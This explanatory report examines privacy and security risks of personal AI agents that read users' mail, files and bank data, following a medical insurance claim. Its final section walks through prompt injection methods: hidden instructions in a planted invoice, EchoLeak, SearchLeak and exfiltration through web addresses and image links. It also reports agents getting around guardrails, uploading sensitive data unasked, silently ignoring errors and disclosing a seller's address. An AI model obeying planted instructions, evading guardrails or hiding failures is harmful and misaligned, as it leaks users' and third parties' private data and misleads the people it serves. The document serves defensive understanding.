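# Security and privacy risks of AI agents given access to a person's private documents

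## How a personal AI agent reads and uses private documents

A personal AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task for someone over many steps by calling tools such as file search, email or a web browser. People use these agents for tasks that involve private documents, such as filing a tax return, requesting a refund or making an insurance claim. To do these tasks, the agent must be able to read the documents and often to send information to someone else. Most of its security and privacy risks come from the combination of these two abilities. Outsiders may steal data, but the agent may also cause harm without an attacker by sharing too much, doing something nobody asked for, or reporting a wrong total.

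These products spread within a year. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads and changes files on the user's computer, at first only to subscribers on plans of $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep working after the user has closed the app, also began on personal plans that started at $100, and reached the cheaper Plus plan in December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI suggests household uses, such as catching a rise in the internet bill, or noticing that a television the user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves. For both tasks, the agent has to read the user's bills and receipts.

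### A medical claim, step by step

Suppose a person asks an agent to find all of the year's medical expenses in their email, cloud drive and bank statements, and to send a claim to their insurer. The email contains a dentist's invoice, the drive contains photographs of pharmacy receipts, and a bank statement shows a card payment to a physiotherapist. The files and messages also include a bill for their daughter's therapy sessions and years of mail unrelated to health.

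The user's request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. At the start, the context contains the provider's standing instructions, a description of each tool, whatever the agent has stored about the user, and the request.

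The model's first output is probably a tool call rather than a reply to the user. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a mailbox search for "invoice", "receipt" or "clinic" since 1 January. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) described this mechanism when OpenAI first offered it to developers. The developer's code sends the model a list of functions, the model returns a description of the one to call, and the code runs it and passes the result back. Agents still work this way. Because the model only proposes actions, any limit that must hold even when the model's judgment is poor has to be enforced by the harness or the outside service.

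To run the search, the harness uses a connector, a link that lets an agent read from or act in an outside account. When the user set up the connector, the mail service had them log in and approve the access, then issued an access token, a string of characters that the harness sends with each request in place of a password. The token shows that the user gave permission but contains no information about the errand. Unless the service offers narrower permissions, the token that lets the harness find the dentist's invoice also gives it access to every other message.

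Say the search returns sixty messages, each with a sender, a subject and a line of text. The harness adds these to the context and calls the model again. The model picks some to open, and the harness copies their full text and attachments into the context. This copying matters for privacy because, unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the context goes to the provider's servers. The provider therefore receives even the emails that the agent opens and then discards as irrelevant.

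An agent may read bank statements saved as files in the person's drive, or it may have a live link to the account. Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT's link, which runs through the data company Plaid, covers more than 12,000 institutions and is read-only, so the chatbot can see transactions but cannot move money. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a comparable account-linking feature for Claude from November, for US subscribers. Read-only access protects the money but does much less to protect the information, because the agent can take whatever it reads through the bank connector and write it into an email through the mail connector.

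The context grows with each round. In 2023 the long-context model that Willison described took 16,000 tokens (fragments of words, not access tokens). Claude Opus 5 takes up to 1 million, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That is enough to hold several long novels, but not many people's mailboxes. The agent therefore searches instead of reading everything, and a receipt that matches none of its search words can stay unread. When a conversation nears the limit, Claude's software summarises the earlier messages to make room. The model may then have only a line in a summary about an invoice it read in the first few minutes.

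The model then drafts the claim, which includes a table of dates, clinics and amounts, a total, and a set of files to attach. To do this, it has to make several decisions that the user didn't specify. One dentist visit can appear as an invoice, a scanned receipt and a card payment, and the model should count it only once. It also has to decide whether to include painkillers bought without a prescription, and the daughter's therapy if she is on the same policy. For proof of payment, it has to choose between attaching the whole bank statement and only the relevant line.

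Finally, the harness sends the email to the insurer, either immediately or after showing the user the draft. Some connectors gained this ability only recently. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector could search but not write until July 2026, when Anthropic added tools to draft and send email, which an organisation's administrators have to switch on. If the insurer takes claims only through its website, an agent with a browser may be able to submit the claim there. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that Dots can now sign in to sites through a password manager. The user can discard the draft until it is sent, at which point the insurer has the files.

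The agent may also keep some of what it reads in its memory, where it stores information about the user for later sessions. Claude's memory is a set of entries that the user can edit or delete, and since August 2026 it has excluded topics such as health unless the user turns them on. This setting works only as well as the system sorts information by topic, which can be difficult because an entry such as "sends a physiotherapy bill to the insurer every month" describes an errand but also contains health information.

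### What differs from a chatbot and from ordinary software

With a plain chatbot, the user chooses a document and pastes it in, so they know exactly what the provider received. The chatbot only returns text, which the user can ignore if it is bad. An agent chooses which documents to read. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), which introduced an agent named ChatGPT Work, the software works out from the prompt when to draw on a connected app, though the user can also name one. Tasks can run for hours, and they can start on a schedule or in response to an event. The person with the medical claim may therefore see a finished table and never learn which forty messages the agent opened to make it.

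Ordinary software can separate instructions from data more reliably than an AI agent can. A programmer writes an accounting program's instructions beforehand, and the program reads a bank statement as data. If a payment reference says "send this file to the following address", a properly built program stores that text as a payment reference, though attackers have for decades exploited programs that got this separation wrong. A language model receives the provider's instructions, the user's request and a private document, such as a dentist's invoice, as one stream of text. Markers show where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give the parts different weight, but no mechanism in the model guarantees that it will. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if the user had given them.

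The developer also cannot have the agent ignore every instruction it finds in a document. If the insurer's last email asks for itemised bills and a particular form, the user wants the agent to comply.

### The products of late 2026

The large AI laboratories sell general work agents that users can give access to their own files and accounts. Claude Cowork started as a desktop program with access to folders the user selects, and PPC Land noted at its launch that it could turn screenshots of expenses into a spreadsheet. In September 2026, Anthropic began making everything Cowork does available from any Claude conversation, so users no longer pick a mode and it has become hard to tell from the outside whether they are using a chatbot or an agent. ChatGPT Work connects to services including Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive, and on a desktop computer it can also click and type in the user's programs.

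A newer group of agents from the same companies stays on all the time. Meta's Muse, released in September, can access apps for email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home, as Paul reported in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (2026). Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an emulated computer in the cloud, and keeps working while the user is away. OpenAI's Dots have a similar design and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), a Dot can use only read-only tools for background research it does unasked, and it needs the user's approval for purchases. Anthropic's Claude Duet is still a preview with a waiting list for US subscribers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026). MK's *Your AI agent will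 run your errands* (2026) also counts Google's Gemini Spark as a personal agent.

How much a personal AI agent can reach depends on what its user has agreed to. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, reports that a new Dot has little access beyond its own cloud computer and asks for more as tasks require it, at a pace he found natural. This is a sensible way to begin, but it lets access accumulate. An agent given access to a mailbox to book travel in October may well still have it in December, when it is working on a different task.

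Assistants built into office suites, such as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, need fewer connections because the suite already holds the user's mail and files. Willison (2026) noted in May that Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, which gave attackers a way to access files.

Agentic browsers read and click through web pages on the user's behalf, often on sites where the user is already logged in. They seem to be disappearing as a separate product. In July, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue its Atlas browser, with a target date of 9 August according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, and put a browser into the ChatGPT desktop app instead. Anthropic offers a Chrome extension, where users can choose to approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without further questions.

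Finally, some agents are self-hosted, meaning that people install and run them themselves. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that works through the messaging service of the user's choice. According to Willison, it had over 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old. Meta modelled Muse on it. The user of a self-hosted agent decides which limits, if any, the harness enforces. Files and access tokens can stay on the user's machine, but if a provider runs the model, the context still goes to that provider.

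### Who can come to harm, and how

Exposing a user's private documents can harm other people as well as the user. The documents can include a daughter's therapy bill, a joint account that shows a partner's spending, and emails that friends wrote in confidence. These people didn't set up the connector that gives the agent access, and they can't revoke it.

Security researchers write most about the danger of planted text. Anyone who can email the user can put text in front of the agent, so the mailbox is full of untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user could have written. A fake invoice could include an instruction in small print to forward the year's bank statements. Willison argues that data theft becomes possible once a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The insurance errand needs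 all three. Keverenge reports that OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which could give attackers another way in, depending on who is allowed to write to them.

Even without an attacker, the provider or the recipient can end up with more information than the task requires. If the insurer needs the physiotherapist's bill but gets the full bank statement, it also learns about the rent, the donations and the bar tabs. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, give the example of a shopping agent that passes the user's home address to an outside tool although the address never appears in its answer. They therefore argue that privacy has to be judged for the whole system of model, memory, retrieval and tools. A model that has memorised nothing about the user can still be part of a system that discloses the user's secrets. Theirs is a position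 paper with hypothetical examples and no measurements, but the point follows from the way the context fills up.

It has also happened in practice. Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026) that Muse gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The disclosure served the task, since a buyer needs an address at some point, but the seller had not consented to it.

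An agent can also exceed its task or misread it. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he keeps such agents away from his email and bank details partly for this reason and partly because somebody could take advantage of them. Paul saw internal posts in which Meta employees described such behaviour in Muse. One agent uploaded sensitive information without permission. Another, asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. These are employees' accounts of tests around the time of launch, and they don't show how often this happens. In the case of the medical claim, an agent might notice a missing form and write to the user's employer for it, which would reveal the treatment.

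An agent can also make mistakes that nobody notices. Another Meta employee had Muse watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about fifteen minutes and ignored other errors without reporting them. Similarly, an agent preparing an insurance claim can skip a folder or count a dental bill twice and still produce a plausible total. The user delegated the job to avoid reading the papers, so they are poorly placed to catch the mistake before the claim goes to the insurer under their name.

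## How private information is exposed without an attacker

The person making the medical claim can lose control of their papers even if nobody attacks the agent. On nearly every run, the provider keeps copies of what the agent opened, even when the agent does its job perfectly. The agent may also pass information to an insurer, a website or another program that does not need it.

### What the provider keeps, and for how long

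When Claude searches a Gmail account, the emails it retrieves stay on Anthropic's servers with the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Deleting the chat deletes them. Anthropic also logs the inputs and results of tool calls. OpenAI also keeps data from an app connected to ChatGPT for as long as it keeps the conversation that used it, and disconnecting the app only stops future access. If a user revokes the mail connector after sending the claim, the invoices and bank statements are still stored with the chat, which the user may not realize.

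OpenAI says that, for business customers, ChatGPT processes only the passages it retrieves from a connected file and does not attach the whole file to the conversation. This limits exposure when the agent needs one line of a bank statement, but much less when it has to search twelve statements for payments to clinics.

Deleting the chat may leave other copies of the information. ChatGPT can save files, possibly including the finished table of clinics, dates and amounts, separately from the conversation that produced them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, these files remain after the user deletes the chat. Memories are also stored separately, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. To clean up after the errand, the user would have to delete the chat, the saved files and any memories, and then disconnect the accounts.

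Anthropic and OpenAI keep chats on personal plans until the user deletes them, then erase them from their systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company can keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training. If an automated system flags a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Removing the account details is not enough to de-identify a chat about medical bills, because the text of an invoice includes a name and address.

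Business terms shorten storage in some products but not in others. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that data from developers who use Claude through its programming interface is automatically deleted within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, policy enforcement and services where the customer controls storage. But Claude for Work keeps chats until someone deletes them, as personal plans do. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* describes the same default for ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, although the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a fixed period.

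Some organisations have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. This has become harder to get for Anthropic's strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, the company has kept prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one will work.

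Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduces a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new safeguards can give protection equivalent to zero retention. The change did not affect personal plans, where Anthropic already stored everything. It could affect someone who uses an insurance or tax app built on Claude, because the app maker's old promise of zero retention may not cover the newest models.

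Someone who reads the log, or trace, of an agent's tool calls can learn private information without seeing the documents. For example, searches for "physiotherapy", "therapist" and the name of the user's daughter can reveal details about the user's health and family. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) uses invented users and recorded runs of real tools to examine how much of a user's profile can be inferred from such traces. It recommends that companies keep traces for less time, record less detail in them and restrict the linking of traces from different services.

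### Who can read the copies, train on them or demand them

By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the chats that the company keeps under the 30-day rule for its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a chat if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company can also use chats flagged for safety review on personal plans, including to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has refused ordinary training.

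If a person runs the errand from a work account, their employer may be able to see the conversation. ChatGPT Business administrators do not automatically get access to members' private conversations, but in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators can obtain conversations through a compliance system if the organisation has set it up. The available records can include ChatGPT's queries to a connected app and information about the responses. For the medical claim, the employer's staff could see a search for therapy bills.

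Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains its models on business customers' data by default. On personal plans, both let the user decide whether their chats can be used to improve the models, and both exclude the raw material that comes through a Gmail or Drive connector. But if the user allows training, Anthropic may use Claude's responses that contain specific information from the connectors. OpenAI likewise makes an exception for Google data that appears in ChatGPT's response, and for anything the user pastes or uploads. In the medical claim, the sixty emails would be excluded, but the agent's response could be used if the user allows training. That response is a table of treatments, clinics and dates, which condenses the most sensitive facts in the mailbox.

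Other providers have different policies. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists training generative AI models among the uses of data from apps connected to Gemini. The training draws on the user's activity in Gemini, which can include data from connected apps, rather than directly on the whole inbox, and it depends on a setting called Keep Activity. Mistral AI's *Do you use my Connectors data for training?* says that Mistral never trains on data its assistant accesses through connectors, even on free plans. A rule like this is easier for a user to rely on than one that depends on whether the agent quoted an email.

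A court can override the deletion periods. In 2025, a court order in the New York Times' copyright case required OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI confirmed that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, and some users were angry that they found out only afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege", a legal protection like the one for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. In its statement on the order, OpenAI repeated its promise to delete within 30 days, except when it has legal or security reasons to keep the data.

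Anthropic's terms contain a similar exception, so the case is relevant to more than one company. A court can demand only what the provider still holds, which is a good reason to delete the chat soon after the insurer pays. But once a preservation order is in force, the provider keeps a chat even after the user deletes it, including when the user has nothing to do with the dispute.

### What stays in the agent's memory

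An agent with memory can retain private information and use it in later tasks. If the user has switched memory on, ChatGPT may use information from connected Google apps to personalise later conversations, and it may share relevant memories with other apps that it calls. Some sources and workflows block new memories, but otherwise a note made during the medical claim could come up in a different task months later, and could reach a company that had no part in the claim.

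*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) is the most detailed test so far of memory in commercial AI agents. It audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people and gave each about 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, including health, finances, family and sensitive life events. The values were rare but plausible, so an agent that produced one had probably learned it from the account. The researchers then worked these facts into ordinary conversations, such as requests for help with a task, without asking the agent to remember anything.

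In their audit, Jarin and colleagues asked what the agents stored, how much of it users could see, and whether different prompts brought out different facts. They also tested whether deletion worked, whether words such as "remember" in pasted text caused extra storage, and whether memories could reach outsiders when the agent took an action. To test memory separately from old chats, they deleted the chat history, left the memory on, and asked about each attribute. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared in the memory list or in an answer to a direct question.

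| Agent | Attributes stored | Attributes shown in the memory list | Answers revealing an attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 59% | 38.6% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | none | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none | 3.7% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% |

The first two columns come from the ordinary conversations. The last column is an average that also includes the conversations with memory cues and several kinds of questions. Replika's storage figure is calculated from the five-agent average of 48.9%. A medical claim contains both health and financial information. ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes, and Claude stored the least overall but kept every financial attribute.

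The gap between the first two columns matters in practice because people can't delete an entry they can't see. Asking the agent "What do you remember about me?" did not close the gap. Questions about single attributes brought out 19 percentage points more, on average, than that general question. If a user checks the memory list after the claim and finds nothing about physiotherapy, the agent may still have that information.

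For the deletion test, the researchers erased the chats and the memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still produced facts such as a history of ulcerative colitis and drug use. Replika revealed mental-health attributes in about 69% of answers after the ordinary conversations. These results are troubling, but they do not prove that any data is kept permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days to erase deleted chats, and the test ended well within that period. Some attributes, such as relationship status, are also easier to guess than others. Anthropic excluded health topics from Claude's memory in August, after the tests.

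Jarin and colleagues then pasted in text about the same person that included phrases such as "remember" or "save this", and asked for it to be summarised or rewritten. The share of attributes stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% in Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% in Claude. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, from ordinary conversations, but it stored half of them after the pasted text. Medical mail often contains such phrases, because clinics ask patients to save a receipt or remember an appointment. The researchers pasted the text in by hand, so they did not show that such phrases have this effect when an agent finds them in a mailbox. Attackers can also plant such phrases.

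In the last test, Gemini emailed an outside recipient with all of its memory switched on, after the conversations that contained memory cues. An attribute counted as leaked if it appeared in the email although nobody had mentioned it in that session. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) leaked at least once. These included a home address, a mother's maiden name, emergency surgery after a miscarriage and heavy drinking. Gemini protected identifiers better than it protected information about life events and health.

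Jarin and colleagues obtained this figure using adversarial or unintentional prompts, so it does not estimate how often an ordinary email from Gemini would contain a secret. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and they tested only Gemini because the other agents did not send email on their own at the time. The experiment shows that an agent with memory can include a fact from one task in an email about another, even when no open document contains that fact.

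### When a disclosure is proper

An agent must disclose some information to send the claim, so it needs a way to tell proper disclosures from improper ones. The usual theory in this field is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information stays private when it flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to web agents and describes a flow by its sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the terms on which the information is shared.

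In the claim email, the sender is the user, acting through the agent, and the recipient is the insurer. If the physiotherapist's invoice states a diagnosis, the subject is also the user, the information is medical, and the terms are that the insurer will use it to decide the claim. This flow is probably proper, since a health insurer often needs to know what treatment it is paying for.

Now suppose the daughter's therapist sent the bill and a note about the sessions in the same email thread, and the agent attaches the whole thread. The sender and recipient are the same as before, and the information is still medical. But the subject is the daughter, and the note records things she said in confidence. The insurer needs the bill to pay for the sessions but has no obvious need for the note.

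Changing any one of the parameters can make a disclosure improper. The physiotherapy diagnosis that was proper in the claim would be improper in an email to the user's employer. It would also be improper for the insurer to use the diagnosis it received for the claim to sell the user something. A filter for sensitive information therefore does not solve the problem. If it blocks all health data, the user cannot send the claim, and if it allows health data to go to insurers, it also lets the therapy note through.

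The theory describes what the agent has to get right, but not which norms apply in a given case. Some insurers want a diagnosis while others want only an itemised bill, and families differ on what a parent may pass on about a child. The agent has to infer these norms from a mailbox and a one-line request.

### Why retrieval leaves the model to guard every secret

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests contextual integrity using cases with definite answers. Real-life norms are often ambiguous, and publishing a collection of real secrets would be unethical, so the researchers generated four communities with 48 invented users and 31,972 documents, including emails, group chats, purchases and conversations with an AI assistant. Each secret comes with a list of the people who know it, so the researchers could always tell whether the assistant was allowed to share it.

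The assistant answered on the user's behalf while another model played someone who wanted to learn the secret. In some conversations this person asked outright, and in others they only steered toward the subject, for example by talking about 1980s music when the user was planning a surprise 80s party. Each conversation ran for up to ten rounds, and the researchers counted only complete disclosures as leaks. The five assistants ran on Kimi-K2, Qwen3-30B, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-Nano.

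With an ordinary prompt, the assistants leaked the secret in 15.80% of conversations on average. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest rate, 26.56% under direct questions, while GPT-5-Nano leaked in about 6% of conversations. Steering drew out the secret almost as often as direct questions did, averaging 15.28% compared with 16.31%. Adding an instruction to protect the user's secrets reduced the overall average to 5.12%. Llama-4-Maverick's rate under direct questions fell from 18.72% to 0.46%, but Kimi-K2's rose from 14.58% to 18.13%.

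The privacy instruction had almost no effect on what the assistant retrieved. It fetched a document containing the secret in 62.80% of turns without the instruction and 62.34% with it. Before each reply, a search tool added passages from the user's documents to the context if they were close in meaning to the conversation, without checking who was allowed to know what they contained. In an example from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a user tells a colleague in private that they plan to resign, and later asks for an email to their manager about future goals. The resignation chat is about the user's future, so the search finds it and the draft announces the new job.

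Once a secret is in the context, only the model's judgment keeps it out of the reply, and the model has to make that judgment again in every turn. Small error rates therefore add up. If 5.12% of conversations leak and each is independent, the chance of at least one leak in twenty conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.0512)^20, or about 65%. Leaks should be less common in ordinary email, because the recipient seldom spends ten rounds trying to extract a secret.

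The tested models were small or older, so the percentages are a poor guide to how agents behave in late 2026. Those agents also choose their own search terms, which gives them some control over what they find. But a mailbox search for "therapist" will still return both the bill and the confidential note, and even a better model has to decide what to disclose. Limiting what the search can return would leave fewer of these decisions to the model.

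Refusing more often would not solve the problem either. Even with the privacy instruction, the assistants withheld secrets from people entitled to know them in 27.80% of conversations, down from about 36%. If an agent makes this mistake with the insurer, it leaves out the diagnosis and the insurer rejects the claim.

### Oversharing through tools and websites

When an agent uses several tools for a task, each tool receives data, and the user may see only the last recipient. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 2,150 cases. In one workflow, similar to the medical claim, the agent files an insurance claim, verifies the customer's identity, uploads documents, gets an estimate, arranges the payout and hands the case to a team. Each case specifies which private facts each tool needs.

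The example of a medical visit has seven facts and five tools, which makes 35 pairs of one fact and one tool. The tool that records the visit may receive the patient's symptom, but the payment tool may not. Of the 35 pairs, 15 are allowed and 20 are forbidden. The main measure is the share of forbidden pairs in which the agent discloses the fact to the tool. If the agent calls each tool once, writes the symptom into the payment note and puts the phone number in the message to the next team, the rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%.

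Hu and colleagues ran nine models through software based on OpenClaw, with simulated business systems that recorded everything they received. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1, Qwen3.6-plus, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite and MiniMax M2.7. On the 1,150 cases the researchers wrote, the models scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the task, but they also sent private facts to the wrong places. They scored between 19 and 28 on an index that averages five measures of over-disclosure, where zero is best.

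Agents disclosed the most where they could write free text. They disclosed 51% of the facts they should have kept out of tickets, the records that offices use to track a piece of work, and 35% of those they should have kept out of handoff messages to another team. On an insurer's claim form, a box for the policy number limits what an agent can write, but the form may well also have a box marked "notes", which encourages the agent to summarize everything in its context.

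Part of the result depends on how strict the standard is. In the medical example, the standard forbids even the patient's name in the handoff message, though many human clerks would probably include it. Two people who relabelled a sample of the pairs agreed on 93% of them, so the standard is at least consistent. The agents also did not receive the list of what was allowed, and users don't usually give their agent such a list.

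An agent can disclose private information to a website through its actions, even if it types nothing. Roh and colleagues gave web agents shopping requests mixed with irrelevant personal details, such as a divorce or a monthly income, and had them shop on Amazon and eBay. An agent looking for glucose test strips might type "for recently divorced women" into the search box. It might also click a filter or scroll through a category that reveals the same thing, and the site can record all of this. The researchers ran 180 tasks on each combination of two agent programs (Browser-Use and AutoGen) and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), for a total of 1,080 runs.

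Agents usually disclosed more through clicks and other navigation than through typing. With GPT-4o and Browser-Use on Amazon, the researchers counted 905 direct disclosures through navigation and 182 through text, though the same combination on eBay produced 28 through navigation and 58 through text. Some of the details were fairly harmless, such as a preference for Bluetooth. Still, a tool that checks only what the agent types would miss many disclosures, because choosing "mental health" from a menu on an insurer's website reveals as much to the company as typing it.

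Roh and colleagues also tried telling the agent to leave out irrelevant information. In a small test with 13 invented users, the rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suggest that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore. Together with Kimi-K2's result in PrivacyBench, this is a good reason not to rely on a prompt instruction, even though one helped most of the models in that benchmark.

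Removing the irrelevant details before the agent saw them worked much better. With Browser-Use, the agent disclosed less and completed 99.4% of its shopping tasks, up from 73.4%. The medical claim is harder to clean up this way. The researchers had invented the details and knew in advance which ones the task needed, but in a real mailbox, a person or program has to read the therapist's email to find out that the claim needs the bill and not the note.

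## How instructions hidden in documents lead an agent to leak data

An attacker can also cause a leak deliberately by putting instructions where the agent will read them. In the medical claim example, the attacker needs only the user's email address, because the agent searches the mailbox and reads whatever looks relevant.

### Why a model can take a document's text as a command

Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types part of a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and a badly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the program send the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never treats the surname as part of the command.

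Language models have no strict separation between instructions and data, because the markers that separate the user's request from an email are tokens in the same sequence as the text. The model learns in training to give less weight to commands inside the email, but this can fail when the wording is unlike anything in the training examples.

An agent also can't tell from the wording alone whether a command is legitimate. An insurer's request for itemised bills can be identical to one from a stranger posing as the insurer. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models cannot reliably judge instructions by where they came from. He adds that a model may respond differently to the same text each time, so a defence that worked once may fail on the next run. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes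 indirect prompt injection as a problem that developers can't solve with a single fix.

### A planted invoice, step by step

Suppose an attacker sends the user an email that looks like an invoice from a clinic. A person who opens it sees an amount and a due date. The email also contains a paragraph in tiny white letters. The harness may copy this paragraph into the context with everything else, because it extracts text and ignores formatting. The attacker may not need to hide the paragraph at all, since the user leaves the reading to the agent and may never open the email.

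The agent first has to find the email. The medical claim makes this easy, because a search for "invoice" or "clinic" will return the planted message along with the real ones. It is harder when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how his team at Aim Labs handled this when attacking Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an employee's mail, files and chats. The researchers wrote one long email with sections on many workplace topics. Retrieval systems often split long documents into passages, so each section gave the email another chance to match the employee's question.

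Once the planted email is in the context, the model may treat the hidden paragraph as part of its task and call a tool to open the year's bank statements. The harness treats this like any other tool call and runs it with the access token that the user approved, which brings the statements into the context. The attacker doesn't need a password for the cloud drive. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an outsider leads the model to use data that the outsider has no right to. He compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged program to reach protected files.

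The model then passes the data to a tool, or puts it in its answer in a form that makes the user's browser send it out. It can still finish the claim properly, so the user sees the table they asked for. The EchoLeak email also led Copilot to leave that email out of its list of sources, which removed the most obvious clue.

### The three conditions for theft

The theft should fail if any one of Willison's three conditions is missing, because the attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to carry the instruction, and a way to send the data out. However, it is hard to be sure that a condition is missing.

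An agent needs private data to prepare a medical claim. The user can limit what the agent could leak by giving it access to a folder of receipts instead of the whole drive, but it could still leak anything in that folder.

Removing untrusted content is hard. Even if the agent reads only mail from known clinics and the insurer, an attacker may have broken into a clinic's account, or a clinic may forward text that someone else wrote. Instructions may also reach the agent from outside the documents it reads. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Varonis found in the enterprise version of Copilot's search. The web address of a Copilot search contains the user's search words, and Copilot followed instructions placed there. An employee who clicked an attacker's link went to a genuine Microsoft page, where Copilot began searching their mailbox according to the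 instructions in the link. Letting Copilot read only trusted documents would not have stopped this, because the instructions were in the link.

A single connector can meet all three conditions. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, where programmers keep public and private code. Anyone can post a problem report on a public project. An agent that reads the report can follow instructions in it to open the owner's private code, then publish what it finds as a proposed change to the public project. A mail connector that can search and send also meets all three conditions, since it gives the agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

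Companies usually intervene by restricting the agent's outward communication. Willison lists 14 cases of flaws that could leak data between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iPhones. He says the vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This stops that particular attack, but the model can still follow the planted instruction, and another route may be open.

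### How the data gets out

The most obvious way for an agent to leak data is to send a message. An agent that can email the user's insurer can email anyone, unless the software that runs it restricts the recipients. An agent can also upload a bank statement to a cloud drive and give an outsider permission to open it.

An agent that is only allowed to read web pages can still leak data to an attacker. When it requests a page, it sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain extra text, such as a diagnosis. The server's owner can then read that text in the server's log. A link in the agent's answer can leak data the same way if the user clicks it.

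An image can leak data without the user clicking anything. Many chat programs display images in the model's answers, and the browser automatically requests each image from its address. If the model has put part of a bank statement into that address, the browser sends the data out as soon as the answer appears on screen. To prevent this, developers limit the sites from which the browser can load images, but researchers have repeatedly got around the limit by finding a permitted site that passes the data on.

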